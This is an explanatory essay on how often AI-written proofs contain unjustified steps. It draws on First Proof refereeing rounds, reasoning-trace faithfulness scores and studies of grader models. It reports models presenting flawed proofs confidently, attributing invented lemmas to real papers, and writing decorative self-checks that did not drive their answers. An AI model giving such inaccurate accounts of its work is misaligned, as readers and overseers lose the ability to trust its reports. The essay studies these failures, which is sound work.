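Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, tested large pretrained models on ordinary mathematics problems, one step at a time. They changed the numbers in a step slightly, stopped the model right after it, and asked for the final result. Let P(C, s) be the probability that the model then gives its original answer, where s is the step and C is the text before it, and let s′ and C′ be the versions with altered numbers. The True-Thinking Score of the step is

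$$\tfrac12\Big(\big|P(C,s)-P(C,s')\big| + \big|P(C',s)-P(C',s')\big|\Big).$$

The first difference is large if the answer needs the step even when the earlier text is intact. The second is large if a correct step can steer the model to the answer when the earlier text contains errors. Zhao and colleagues call a step with a score of at most 0.005 "decorative". On the MATH benchmark, such steps made up nearly 60% of the traces of Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% of those of Kimi-K2.6, and nearly 30% of those of Nemotron3-Super-120B. In some of these steps, the model appeared to check its own work. After the researchers altered the earlier numbers, a model could write a correct check and still give the wrong answer.

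The score probably underrates some early steps. A definition near the start of a trace may be essential later, but a model made to answer right after it may be far from the solution whether the definition is right or wrong. Later steps did score higher on average. A second experiment partly addresses this objection. When Zhao and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the steps and had the model answer from the rest, accuracy barely fell, but it fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps.

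This second result also counts against the view that the words hardly matter, since altering or removing certain steps changes the answer. The graph-colouring study by Heyman and Zylberberg counts against it too, because most of DeepSeek-R1's wrong answers would have been justified if the edges it invented in its text had been real. Pretrained models evidently use part of what they write, but a reader can't tell which part from the text alone.

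Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI takes the opposite view from Kambhampati. He told Quanta Magazine that the model behind the unit distance proof "is reasoning like a human would", and he dismissed critical papers from the summer of 2025. But his specific objection was to a study by Apple researchers in which accuracy collapsed on harder puzzles. He said the results came from a quirk of training in models that are now obsolete. That objection doesn't address the maze experiments, which used purpose-built models, or the step scores, which include models from 2026. He may still be right that frontier models behave differently, but outsiders can't run these tests on them without the raw traces.

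### Relying on the written argument

A reader can judge whether an answer is right by the model's record on similar problems or by the argument it gives. Whether the steps in the trace led to the answer matters for predicting or monitoring the model, but not for judging the argument. A proof can be sound even if the model reached its answer another way, and steps that did lead to the answer can still contain a gap.

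An unverified assertion leaves a gap in the argument, and the reader can judge it only by how often the model is right when it makes that kind of claim without proof. That rate is rarely known. It may well be lower than the model's overall accuracy, because models often skip the steps that they can't prove. If Kambhampati's group is right about reasoning traces, a reader also can't treat a confident tone, or a remark such as "I have checked this", as a sign that the model has a justification it didn't write down.

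One reply, which Quanta Magazine reports, is to accept that the models are opaque and verify their results, as biologists do with the protein structures AlphaFold predicts. This works when the result can be tested separately from the reasoning, as with a structure or a solution to an equation, but a theorem can only be verified by checking its proof.

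## How often expert readers find gaps in AI proofs

Since 2025, mathematicians have refereed the proofs of reasoning models in several organised tests. For *Proof or Bluff?*, expert judges graded models on the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad within hours of the problems' release. Gemini 2.5 Pro earned about 25% of the points, and every other model earned less than 5%. But by that July, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), one of its reasoning models had scored 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Most of the later evidence comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians test AI systems on problems from their own unpublished research.

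### Ten questions in February 2026

*First Proof* (Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues, 2026) contains ten questions, most of them taken from lemmas in larger works. Each had a human proof of about five pages or less that had never appeared in public, so a model could not look it up. The organisers encrypted their proofs, invited anyone to try the questions, and released the answers on 13 February.

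They had already tried many of the questions on GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3.0 Deep Think, allowing one attempt each. The Sociable reports that the models confidently produced proofs for all ten questions, but only two held up under expert review.

OpenAI ran an unreleased model on the same questions and at first believed that six of its proofs were probably correct. After reading the organisers' commentary and other mathematicians' analysis, the company concluded that one of the six, for problem 2, was wrong. It still believed the other five had a high chance of being correct. OpenAI had missed the flaw at first even though its staff had helped the model. They sometimes suggested retrying strategies that had looked fruitful, asked for more detail after experts had commented, and for some problems chose the best of several attempts.

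The public effort as a whole did better than any single system. Harvard FAS counts "at least six" of the ten questions as solved, and the mathematician Daniel Litt estimates "maybe eight" in Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*. These totals count a question as solved if anyone's model solved it, so they don't show how often individual proofs were right. Litt said the models also produced "thousands and thousands of pages of garbage". According to Harvard FAS, some of the solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much people had helped. The organisers therefore decided to run and grade the next round themselves.

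### Blind refereeing in June 2026

*First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested four systems on ten new problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro received a single prompt per problem. The other three systems were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and combine the results. ProofCouncil, from ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, and the UCLA Moonshot Harness relied mainly on GPT-5.5 Pro, while Princeton's Momus used Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each system had 24 hours and no human help.

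The organisers had screened the ten problems on several models, including GPT-5.5 at high settings and Claude Opus 4.7, with a limit of 30 minutes, and none of those models solved any of them. The results therefore apply to problems that strong models fail when they have little time, and models could well succeed more often on typical research lemmas.

Thirty experts met at Harvard on 4 and 5 June to referee the solutions, which carried animal names in place of the systems' names. At least two referees read each solution. If they found an error or gap, they had to decide whether a mathematician in the field could be trusted to fix it without anyone reviewing the correction. If so, the solution needed minor revisions, and if not, it needed major revisions or deserved rejection. A comprehensible and correct solution could not fall below "minor revisions", however poor its writing or citations.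 The editors then gave each solution one verdict:

| System | Essentially flawless | Minor revisions | Major revisions | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | 2 | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Momus | 0 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

ProofCouncil has only nine verdicts because repeated server errors left it without a solution to problem 6. Technical faults also corrupted some of Momus's runs, so its score probably understates what it could do. Of the 39 solutions, 17 passed, meaning they needed at most minor revisions. Excluding Momus, 16 of 29 passed.

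In at least four of the 22 failures, the system stated that its solution was partial, so the reader did not have to search for the gap. In all five of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's failures, by contrast, the decisive step relied on a citation that did not establish it, even though the prompt had asked for "either complete proofs or careful citations for all intermediate statements". For problem 4, the model quoted a theorem essentially equivalent to the one it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's author, but that paper contains no such statement.

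Like An and colleagues, the referees found that the proofs tended to work out routine parts in full and gloss over the hardest steps.

A proof can receive a passing verdict and still contain unverified assertions. In its solution to problem 9, ProofCouncil called some results "standard" although they come from recent papers. It listed the right papers in the bibliography but never cited them in the text. Both referees asked only for minor revisions, because a reader who knows the literature can match each claim to its source.

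### What it would take to fill a gap

Some of the gaps the referees found would take a minute to fill, and others would take years. One referee found a step unclear in the UCLA system's proof for problem 2, which concerns a variant of the Möbius band. The step turned out to follow immediately from a formula in linear algebra textbooks, and the proof passed.

Problem 8 is to determine whether a certain symmetry of a matroid, a combinatorial abstraction of linear independence, extends to a larger collection of geometric objects. ProofCouncil's answer depended on the assertion that a particular formula always describes objects of the right kind. The system presented this as a fact from the literature, but one of its two citations proves only a special case and the other is irrelevant. The referees spent a lot of time on the assertion and concluded that it is probably true but would take substantial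 work to prove. They debated whether to ask for major revisions, and the editors rejected the proof.

In problem 5, a curve fluctuates at random under a heat equation, with an extra push concentrated at height zero. The task is to prove or disprove that the curve has at most one invariant distribution, which is a probability distribution over shapes that the random motion leaves unchanged. The claim is true. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's argument started from a known invariant distribution, μ, and had to show that, from every starting shape, the curve has no chance of entering any set of shapes to which μ gives probability zero. The result it cited for this step covers only almost every starting shape, so the argument did not rule out a second invariant distribution concentrated on the exceptions.

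Suppose a system has two states and never moves from one to the other, and μ puts all its probability on state 1. Almost every start under μ is then state 1, and from there the system never reaches state 2. But the distribution that puts all its probability on state 2 is also invariant, so there are two invariant distributions. A condition on almost every start would miss the second one, so the condition has to cover every start, including state 2.

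The model had described the stronger property as the "key point" of its proof, but it misquoted a theorem to obtain it. All three referees recommended rejection, and Abouzaid and colleagues note that a non-expert would have trouble pinpointing the error. ProofCouncil filled this gap using largely the same underlying model. It proved an estimate for the effect of the push, then derived a property of the required kind. The referees rated that proof essentially flawless. The problem cost $313 with ProofCouncil and $11 with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro.

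Problem 3 produced a gap that nobody knows how to fill. Give each of m coins a weight of zero or more, so that the weights add up to 1, and toss the coins, each of which lands heads with probability p. For which p is the total weight of the heads at least p, with probability at least p, whatever the weights? Three equal weights show that p = 0.4 fails. The total reaches 0.4 only if at least two coins land heads, and the probability of that is

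$$3 \times 0.4^2 \times 0.6 + 0.4^3 = 0.352.$$

Similar examples rule out every value between 1/3 and 1 except 1/2. The difficult range is 0 to 1/3. The mathematicians who set the problem had proved the inequality only for p up to 10⁻⁴⁶, and they suspect the whole range may be about as hard as a conjecture that has been open for almost 40 years.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro derived the inequality for the whole range of p from two lemmas, neither of which appears in the sources it cited. One lemma compares sums with unequal weights to sums with equal weights, and the referees pointed out that even a slightly weaker version would imply a form of another open conjecture. The UCLA system also relied on two lemmas that it wrongly attributed to the literature, and the referees constructed a counterexample to one of them. Both proofs failed. ProofCouncil proved the inequality only for p = 1/k, and for p = 2/k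 when k is at least 6. Its proof leaves most of the range open, but passed with minor revisions because the system had proved what it asserted.

The sentences at these four gaps would have looked similar to a reader outside the field. It took specialists to judge how serious each gap was, and even they disagreed about the one in problem 8.

### Negative scores in October 2026

The rules changed for the third batch. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) report in *From Solvers to Research* that thirty experts scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. The human proofs could now be up to twelve pages long. An incorrect solution could receive a negative score for correctness, while a blank or openly partial solution received zero. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that scores ran from −1 to 1 and that a solution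 counted as correct if it scored at least 0.5. That threshold allows minor, easily corrected errors.

First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026) lists the five systems and the models behind them:

| System | Underlying model | Counted correct, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Several, including GPT-6 Astra | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | (called directly) | 7 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
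| Siege, from Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Kimi K3, whose weights are public | 0 |

Siege submitted proofs for only five of the ten problems, and three of them passed. All of Humanize's submissions contained major errors, according to First Proof (2026). Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system. Repeated calls to a model can evidently help, since ProofCouncil solved two more problems than GPT-6 Astra did alone. But they don't guarantee an improvement, since MerLean used the same model and solved three fewer. ProofCouncil's run cost $1,888, compared with $36 for the direct test of GPT-6 Astra.

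Ten problems are too few to establish a failure rate. If they were a random sample, a score of 7 out of 10 would be compatible with a long-run success rate anywhere from about 35% to 93%. The batches can't be pooled into a larger sample because the problems, length limits and definition of a pass differed, and only the October rules penalized submitting a wrong proof. Comparing the batches is also difficult because the reported counts are inconsistent. First Proof describes ProofCouncil's nine correct answers as two more than in the previous batch, but the June verdicts give it six passes, which would make the increase three.

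Still, the improvement is too large to dismiss. In June, no system passed problems 4, 8 or 10. In October, the best systems failed far fewer problems, even though the human proofs could be 50% longer than in June.

The remaining gaps are still hard to find because the proofs are hard to read. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition. Only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions had adequate citations, and ProofCouncil raised that number to seven. In June, one referee called the UCLA system's proof for problem 6 essentially flawless on a technical level, but warned that its tangled arguments made it "quite difficult to check line-by-line".

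### Correct proofs of major open problems

AI systems have also produced correct proofs of major open problems, including the unit distance and cycle double cover results. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, a Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid motion. Jiang and colleagues describe how the proof constructs a flow that starts from rest, is driven by a smooth force, and reaches unbounded speed in finite time. The 166-page manuscript comes with a formal version in Lean.

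In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. The model had instead found existing papers that Thomas Bloom, who maintains a database of Erdős's problems, did not know about. Bloom called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". When OpenAI's Astra proved results on ten long-open problems the following summer, he called the results "big news" and rated them above the unit distance result, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reports.

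These successes are weak evidence of how often an ordinary AI proof has a gap. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem simultaneously for 88 hours, and Lean then checked the result. A user who asks one model for one proof gets it without that much search or a Lean check.

### 722 manuscripts and their readers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts presenting 372 groups of results, which Jiang and colleagues call families. A family may include a main theorem, supporting arguments, consequences and alternative proofs. One family contains a proof that certain L-functions, relatives of the Riemann zeta function, have no zeros with real part greater than 7/8. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer report in *On mass-produced math* (2026) that OpenAI counts 63% of the 372 problems as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases.

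About 42% of the results, or roughly 156, came with a complete proof in Lean. Readers need not search these formal proofs for gaps, but someone must still confirm that each formal statement matches the original problem. According to Leech and colleagues, nobody had done so by 10 October. A Lean file may also cover only part of a manuscript. In the family on Mahler's problem, which concerns the volumes of convex bodies, the formal version includes selected geometric bounds but omits the related inequalities for functions.

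The first corrections came within a day. On 7 October, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts in algebraic geometry because they shared a construction that a sign error had invalidated. This was an error rather than a gap, but it shows how one bad step can undermine every paper that depends on it. By 10 October, 14 other proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues regard as normal for frontier mathematics. The withdrawn and repaired proofs make up about 2% of the manuscripts. Four days is far too short for experts to read the whole collection, so this figure includes only the problems found so far.

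Readers can't calculate the model's success rate from the collection either, because OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems and selected which results to publish. Outsiders don't know how many of the unpublished attempts ended in an admission of failure and how many in a confident proof with a gap.

The computer scientists Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object that the limit is how much experts can read. In the June test, thirty referees spent two days on 39 solutions of at most twelve pages each, or about a day and a half of one expert's time per solution. At that rate, one person would need around 1,100 days, or more than four working years, to referee the 719 manuscripts that remained after the withdrawals.

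The true figure is probably higher. Research manuscripts can be much longer than twelve pages. The First Proof referees could also compare each solution with a human proof of the same result, but no such proof exists for a problem that was open until this month's release. Readers of the collection also have little information beyond the manuscripts, because OpenAI published its prompts and a condensed account of the model's attempts for only ten of the proofs.

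## How grader models look for unjustified steps

Experts can't read every proof that models write, so researchers often leave the first reading to a grader model, a language model that judges a proof or its steps. A grader can err by accepting a proof with a gap or by rejecting a complete one. How often it makes each error depends on the model, the rule it follows for missing justifications, and whether it is given a reference solution.

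### One grading run

MathArena is a platform from ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT that tests models on mathematics. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes how MathArena graded proofs for the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. Gemini 3.1 Pro turned the reference solutions into a rubric for each problem, listing what a solution must establish to earn credit. Each rubric assigns seven points, at least four of them to the main idea and critical steps, and lists arguments that earn nothing and mistakes that lose points. The team heavily revised most drafts before grading, because some were so rigid that they excluded valid variants of a proof. Afterward, the team found that small wording problems in the rubrics had still often misled the judges.

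Gemini then rewrote every proof in a uniform style without changing the mathematics, so that polished writing would not affect the score. Three judges (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) compared each proof with the rubric, listed its errors and gave it a score from 0 to 7. If their scores were close, the lowest one counted, because model judges tend to grade generously. Otherwise, each judge graded the proof again after reading all three assessments, and the lowest of the new scores counted.

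*Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses the first problem of the 2025 olympiad as an example. This problem can show what a judge does with individual steps. The task is to prove that, for any positive integers k and d, there is a number N such that for every odd n > N, all digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than d. For example, 7² has the digits 3 and 7 in base 14, because 49 = 3 × 14 + 7.

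The reference solution takes N = 2ᵏ⁻¹(d + 1). To see that this works, let $r_i$ be the remainder when $n^k$ is divided by $(2n)^{i+1}$. The digit in position i, counting from 0 at the right, is $r_i/(2n)^i$ rounded down. The main step is the lemma that

$$r_i \ge n^{i+1} \quad \text{for every } i \text{ from } 0 \text{ to } k-1.$$

Both $n^k$ and $(2n)^{i+1}$ are multiples of $n^{i+1}$, so $r_i$ is one too. It can't be zero, because the odd number $n^k$ is not a multiple of an even number. Each digit is therefore at least $n/2^i$ rounded down, which is greater than d when n > N.

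Suppose that a model submits this proof but replaces the argument for the lemma with the word "clearly". Under a rubric in MathArena's format, a judge might score it like this:

| Step in the submitted proof | Points available | Points awarded |
|---|---|---|
| Expresses each digit in terms of the remainder | 1 | 1 |
| States that "clearly" the remainder is at least $n^{i+1}$ | 4 | 0 or 1 |
| Deduces that every digit is greater than d | 2 | 0 to 2 |

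Under MathArena's prompt, a grader gives credit for an intermediate claim only if the proof justifies it adequately ("not merely asserted"). The prompt allows "conservative partial credit" for a plausible step with too little justification, so the lemma might earn one point. The last step follows validly from an unproved claim, and the prompt doesn't specify whether such a step keeps its points. The total is between 1 and 4 out of 7.

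The judges can also run code. Testing the lemma on thousands of odd numbers would turn up no exception, but it would not supply the missing argument. A better clue is that the submitted proof never uses the condition that n is odd. The theorem is false without that condition, since 4² is written 20 in base 8, so the proof must be missing something.

### Two rules for a missing justification

*CombiGraph-Vis* (2025), a collection of 1,135 problems from the Iranian informatics olympiad, uses nearly the opposite rule. Its curators had models look for mistakes in the official solutions, including some introduced by faulty parsing or translation. One prompt asks the model to expand a brief solution into a full proof and to report an error only if it has concrete evidence, such as a counterexample. The model "cannot flag something as wrong simply because it lacks justification". Given the proof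 with "clearly", a model following this prompt would write out the short argument for the lemma and report no error.

The two rules differ in who has to do the work. MathArena's rule requires the writer to justify a claim, and the rule in *CombiGraph-Vis* requires the checker to refute it:

| Claim stated without proof | MathArena | *CombiGraph-Vis* |
|---|---|---|
| True | Little or no credit | Passes |
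| False, and the checker finds a counterexample | No credit | Error |
| False, but the checker finds no evidence against it | Little or no credit | Passes |

A checker can't tell the first case from the third unless it can prove the claim. For example, nobody had evidence against the unproved assertion about matroids in the June round of First Proof. It would have passed under the second rule, but the editors rejected the solution.

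The lenient rule makes sense for its original purpose. The solutions in *CombiGraph-Vis* came from the competition's organisers, usually with a known answer. They were so brief that models often mistook an omitted reason for an error. When a model writes the proof, there is less assurance that somebody has checked the omitted steps.

Some graders apply the lenient rule without being told to. In Yang and colleagues' study, for example, the untrained checker identified the gap in the incomplete proof about the SOS game but accepted the proof anyway.

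### Agreement with expert graders

People on the MathArena team reviewed every solution after the automatic grading. The table compares the final scores, as percentages of the available points, with those that each judge would have given alone:

| Proofs by | After human review | GPT-5.4 as judge | Claude Opus 4.6 as judge | Gemini 3.1 Pro as judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95.2% | 95.8% | 95.8% | 95.2% |
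| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74.4% | 74.4% | 80.4% | 85.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.0% | 47.0% | 58.9% | 66.1% |

GPT-5.4 matched the human scores almost exactly, and so did the three judges combined. Gemini overrated Claude's proofs by 19 percentage points, or about 1.3 points out of 7 per proof. This may be because weak proofs leave more room for undeserved credit. Favouring its own work can't explain it, since Gemini overrated its own proofs by only 11 percentage points.

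This agreement is less impressive because the human reviewers could read the judges' comments before settling on a score. For the two geometry problems, where solutions ran to pages of algebra, the reviewers also assumed that the judges had together found every relevant error. If all three judges missed a gap there, the final scores probably didn't reflect it.

Ospanov and colleagues made a harder test with errors in known locations. They started from correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 olympiad and planted errors that should lower the score by a certain number of points, such as applying a lemma without justification. Two annotators graded the 48 resulting solutions. They gave the same score in 58% of cases and scores within one point of each other in 85%.

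The study measures agreement by quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which penalises each disagreement by the square of its size. The annotators reached 0.76. All the models stayed below 0.70 with the reference solution and marking scheme, and the best reached 0.53 without them. A grader without a reference has to work out what a complete proof needs before it can identify what is missing. Some small models, such as GPT-5-mini, still did better without the extra material, because they often failed to follow the reference solution.

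The table shows results for four models that had the reference and used MathArena's prompt. Each model graded every solution 16 times, and the table uses its most frequent score for each solution. The average error is in points out of 7, and a positive number means the grader was too generous.

| Grader | Kappa | Average error | Kappa with the new method | Average error with the new method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
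| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

The new method makes the model argue for each possible score from 0 to 7. The same model then rates how fair each argument is, giving more ratings to those that could still come out as the fairest. Having to argue for a 2 as well as a 7 seems to make a grader less generous, and Qwen even became too strict. The method needs a reference solution and a marking scheme, so it can't grade proofs of new theorems.

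These results are compatible with MathArena's. A planted error is probably harder to notice than a failed attempt at a proof, because the rest of the solution is correct. The four models compared here also do not include GPT-5.4, the most accurate judge in MathArena's test.

Grader models make similar errors on university mathematics. In *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) had five models prove 272 theorems at the advanced undergraduate and early graduate level. Forty-eight experts and seven models graded the proofs on a scale from 0 to 1. Average scores were too high by up to 0.18 for Claude Opus 4.5, 0.20 for DeepSeek-V3, 0.30 for Qwen 2.5 Max and 0.36 for Llama 4 Maverick. Newer models have since replaced all four.

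Llama 4 Maverick passed 90.2% of the proofs, whereas the experts passed 67.7% and failed 32.3%. Even if Maverick passed every proof that the experts passed, the other 22.5% must have been proofs that they failed, so it passed at least about 70% of the bad proofs.

Graders can also err mainly in the other direction, as Gemini 2.5 Pro did when Mang and colleagues used it to check the reasoning behind correct final answers. A grader's tendency on one kind of task therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will behave on another.

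### Two overrated proofs at the 2026 olympiad

NVIDIA entered an AI system in the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, where official graders marked its proofs. In *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold*, Moshkov, Ge and colleagues (2026) describe how three versions of the Nemotron 3 Ultra model wrote, checked and revised proofs without a proof assistant or any other tool. Two of the versions each checked every proof eight times. The system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 checks. Otherwise, it used the criticism to revise the most promising proofs and tried again.

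The system scored 30 of 42 points, one more than it needed for a gold medal. It received full marks on four problems and one point each on problems 3 and 6. Its own checkers had estimated about 32 points during the contest, and GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 also arrived at about 32 when they graded the proofs afterwards. The whole difference came from problems 3 and 6, so the model graders must have given those two proofs about four points together instead of two.

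Moshkov and colleagues attribute the difference to a blind spot that the two groups of graders share. Two points are little evidence for this explanation, though it may be right. The graders had no official marking scheme, so they may have recognised that the proofs were incomplete and disagreed only about how much the partial progress was worth. The checkers never unanimously accepted a proof for either problem, and the search continued until time ran out. The acceptance rule was therefore right on all six problems, although the average scores were too high.

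The researchers let the search for problem 6 run past the deadline. After almost eight and a half hours, it found a proof that the checkers rated higher than the submitted one but still did not accept. Independent mathematicians, who did not have the official marking scheme either, gave it 4 points out of 7. The checkers' scores were thus useful for comparing the two incomplete proofs, even though they overstated the value of the submitted one.

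### How much detail is enough

A strict grader could object to almost any proof, since human proofs omit steps too. Grader prompts differ in how much they allow a writer to leave out. Gonzalez and colleagues used two rubrics for the same proofs. With one, modeled on the marking of a university course, the grader looks for step-by-step derivations. The other, which the human experts used, allows a step to remain implicit if a specialist would find it trivial.

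The Nemotron system used a more detailed standard to choose among its finished proofs. A step introduced with "clearly" or "similarly" counts only if a reader could routinely reproduce it from what is already on the page. The score then depends on how much work a repair would take:

- 7 points if the proof needs no repair;
- 6 points if a few routine lines would fix it;
- 5 points if a missing part requires real mathematical work but is not the main difficulty;
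- at most 4 points if an essential part is missing, with credit only for what the proof does establish.

The olympiad proof with the unproved lemma would get at most 4 points. Two sentences would complete it, which might be a small enough gap for a 6, but a 6 also requires all the difficult parts to be present, and the lemma is the difficult part of this problem. If the two missing sentences belonged to a routine step of a longer proof, the grader might deduct only one point, or none.

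This standard suits proofs by models, which often spell out the easy steps and skip the hard one. A rule based on the number of omitted lines would miss that pattern. Still, a grader has to identify the hard step, and it may get that wrong if it can't solve the problem itself.

Citations are another difficulty for graders. The judge that Guo and colleagues used marked correct proofs as incomplete because they relied on theorems it didn't recognise. In some MathArena competitions, the instructions similarly limited the models to well-known results, roughly those "famous enough to have a Wikipedia page", and set a score of zero as the penalty for using anything more obscure. This rule is reasonable for an olympiad, whose problems have elementary solutions, but would exclude most research mathematics.

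During the search, the Nemotron system's checkers did not accept a reference to a paper in place of a proof. For the final selection, a proof could cite an established theorem with a recognised name if it stated the theorem correctly and verified the hypotheses. To reject a citation, a judge had to identify a failed hypothesis, an invalid application or a counterexample, and could not reject it merely because it was unfamiliar. A phrase such as "a known result" did not count as a citation, and nearly everything other than a named theorem needed a proof.

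A grader without access to the literature can't reliably distinguish an invented theorem with a plausible name from a real theorem it doesn't know. A strict rule about unfamiliar theorems will therefore reject some correct proofs, while a lenient one will accept some proofs that rely on invented ones. Letting the grader look up the source would reduce both kinds of error.

### Splitting a proof into blocks

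A gap is easier to overlook in a long proof, where the claim and the result that should support it may be pages apart. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to solve this by rewriting the proof before checking it. A language model divides the proof into blocks, each stating its premises, its conclusion and the argument connecting them. The text stays in ordinary language, so the method also works in areas of mathematics that proof assistants can't yet handle.

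The rewritten proof also records which other blocks' conclusions each block uses. These links must not form a loop, because that would make the argument circular. Blocks can inherit assumptions from a larger unit, such as a section that begins by letting S be a vector space.

The model then checks each block separately. Its input contains the block's premises, its argument and the statements of any results it uses, which the model assumes are correct. Another call to the model collects the objections and decides which ones matter, based on how strict the user wants to be. The procedure can run several times, in which case a single objection in any run is enough to reject the proof.

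In one model's solution to a 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problem, for example, an early result shows that a certain set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero elements of S have the same sign. That claim is stronger, since the set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but not the second. The checker, which had the earlier result right next to the lemma, detected the difference.

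A bare assertion should stand out in the same way. In the proof about digits, the lemma would become a block whose only argument is the word "clearly". This works only if the rewriting is faithful, because a model that supplied the missing argument would hide the gap. The procedure can include a step that compares the rewritten version with the original and corrects any differences.

Barkallah and colleagues tested the method on solutions from the June round of First Proof, using the referees' reports as the standard. They left out the weakest of the four systems and kept only proofs that the referees unanimously judged either essentially flawless or in need of major revisions. This left 16 proofs, 13 of which contained a total of 24 errors. GPT-5.5 rewrote and checked the proofs, and could search the web to verify definitions and cited results. For comparison, it also checked the original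 proofs.

| Method, single run | Share of the referees' errors found (recall) | Share of reported errors that matched the referees' (precision) |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and checking in blocks | 0.66 | 0.77 |
| Checking the original proof | 0.54 | 0.76 |

The difference in recall is about three errors out of 24, so the result is encouraging but not firm. GPT-5.5 also compiled the list of errors from the referees' reports and decided which of its own objections matched them. Excluding proofs on which the referees disagreed probably made the test easier too. Additional runs raised the block method's recall only to 0.71 and barely improved that of direct checking.

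The method also did better in larger tests with a smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini. On the 200 competition proofs in *Hard2Verify*, both approaches found about 90% of the wrong steps after eight runs, but checking in blocks raised 28% fewer false alarms. Checking the whole rewritten proof in a single pass also worked better than checking the original, so part of the benefit comes from the rewriting.

The third test used 100 research papers whose authors had later corrected an error. The block method found more of these errors, but both methods still missed roughly 40% of them after eight runs. Both also reported several other errors per paper. Some of those may be real, because the list of known errors contains only those the authors had disclosed.

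### Verdicts that are reliable in one direction

A grader that makes many errors can still save experts time if one of its two verdicts is reliable. The Nemotron panel is a one-sided check of this kind. It accepts a proof only if every judgment is favourable, so its acceptances are much stronger evidence than its rejections.

Moshkov and colleagues measured this on 300 proofs from a practice run. They counted a proof as correct if the jury of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 gave it 7 points. Their error rates imply that 123 proofs were correct and 177 were not, and that the rules accepted these numbers:

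| Rule for accepting a proof | Correct proofs accepted (of 123) | Incorrect proofs accepted (of 177) | Accepted proofs that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| General version of the model, 8 of 8 judgments | 95 | 56 | 63% |
| Most selective version, 8 of 8 judgments | 38 | 8 | 83% |
| The two versions used in the contest, 16 of 16 | 23 | 2 | 92% |
| The same two versions, at least 14 of 16 | 50 | 30 | 63% |

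The contest rule accepted only about 1% of the incorrect proofs but rejected 81% of the correct ones. This trade-off suited the search because accepting an incorrect proof would have ended work on the problem, while rejecting a correct one only delayed it. The rejected proof stayed in the pool and could still be submitted. Allowing two unfavourable judgments would have admitted about one more incorrect proof for every additional correct one.

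Requiring unanimity can't remove errors that all the judges make. Both incorrect proofs that passed had received full marks in all 24 judgments by the three versions of the model. One had only a minor defect, but the other relied on an invalid symmetry argument and reached a wrong answer. The number of such cases may be higher, because the jury that labelled the proofs also consisted of language models.

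How useful the panel's acceptances are to an expert deciding what to read also depends on what share of the proofs are correct. If the panel's error rates apply to 1,000 new proofs and 500 of them are correct, it will accept about 94 correct proofs and 6 incorrect ones. If only 100 are correct, it will accept about 19 correct proofs and 10 incorrect ones, so a third of the accepted proofs will be wrong. In both cases, the panel will reject most of the correct proofs, so the expert can't discard the ones it rejects.

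Saving on the checks themselves can be costly. The Nemotron team tried a quick first round with 3 judgments per proof instead of up to 64, and passed only the best 32 proofs on for revision. When they replayed earlier searches, this step discarded the starting point of the eventually accepted proof in 44% of the problems. Human experts then examined 14 of the accepted proofs that would have been lost and found 13 of them fully correct. (The exception was a problem whose statement lacked some assumptions.)

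A one-sided check can also be reliable when it rejects a proof. If a grader reports a specific error, such as a counterexample to a lemma, an expert can often confirm it much faster than they could referee the whole proof. Suppose that half of 1,000 proofs are flawed and that a grader finds a genuine error in two thirds of the flawed ones. After an expert confirms those errors and dismisses any false alarms, 667 proofs remain, of which 75% are correct. If the grader finds no error, that is therefore some evidence that a proof is correct, but far from enough to accept it. If the grader only reports that a step lacks justification, the expert may need longer to assess the report, because they have to judge whether the missing argument is routine.

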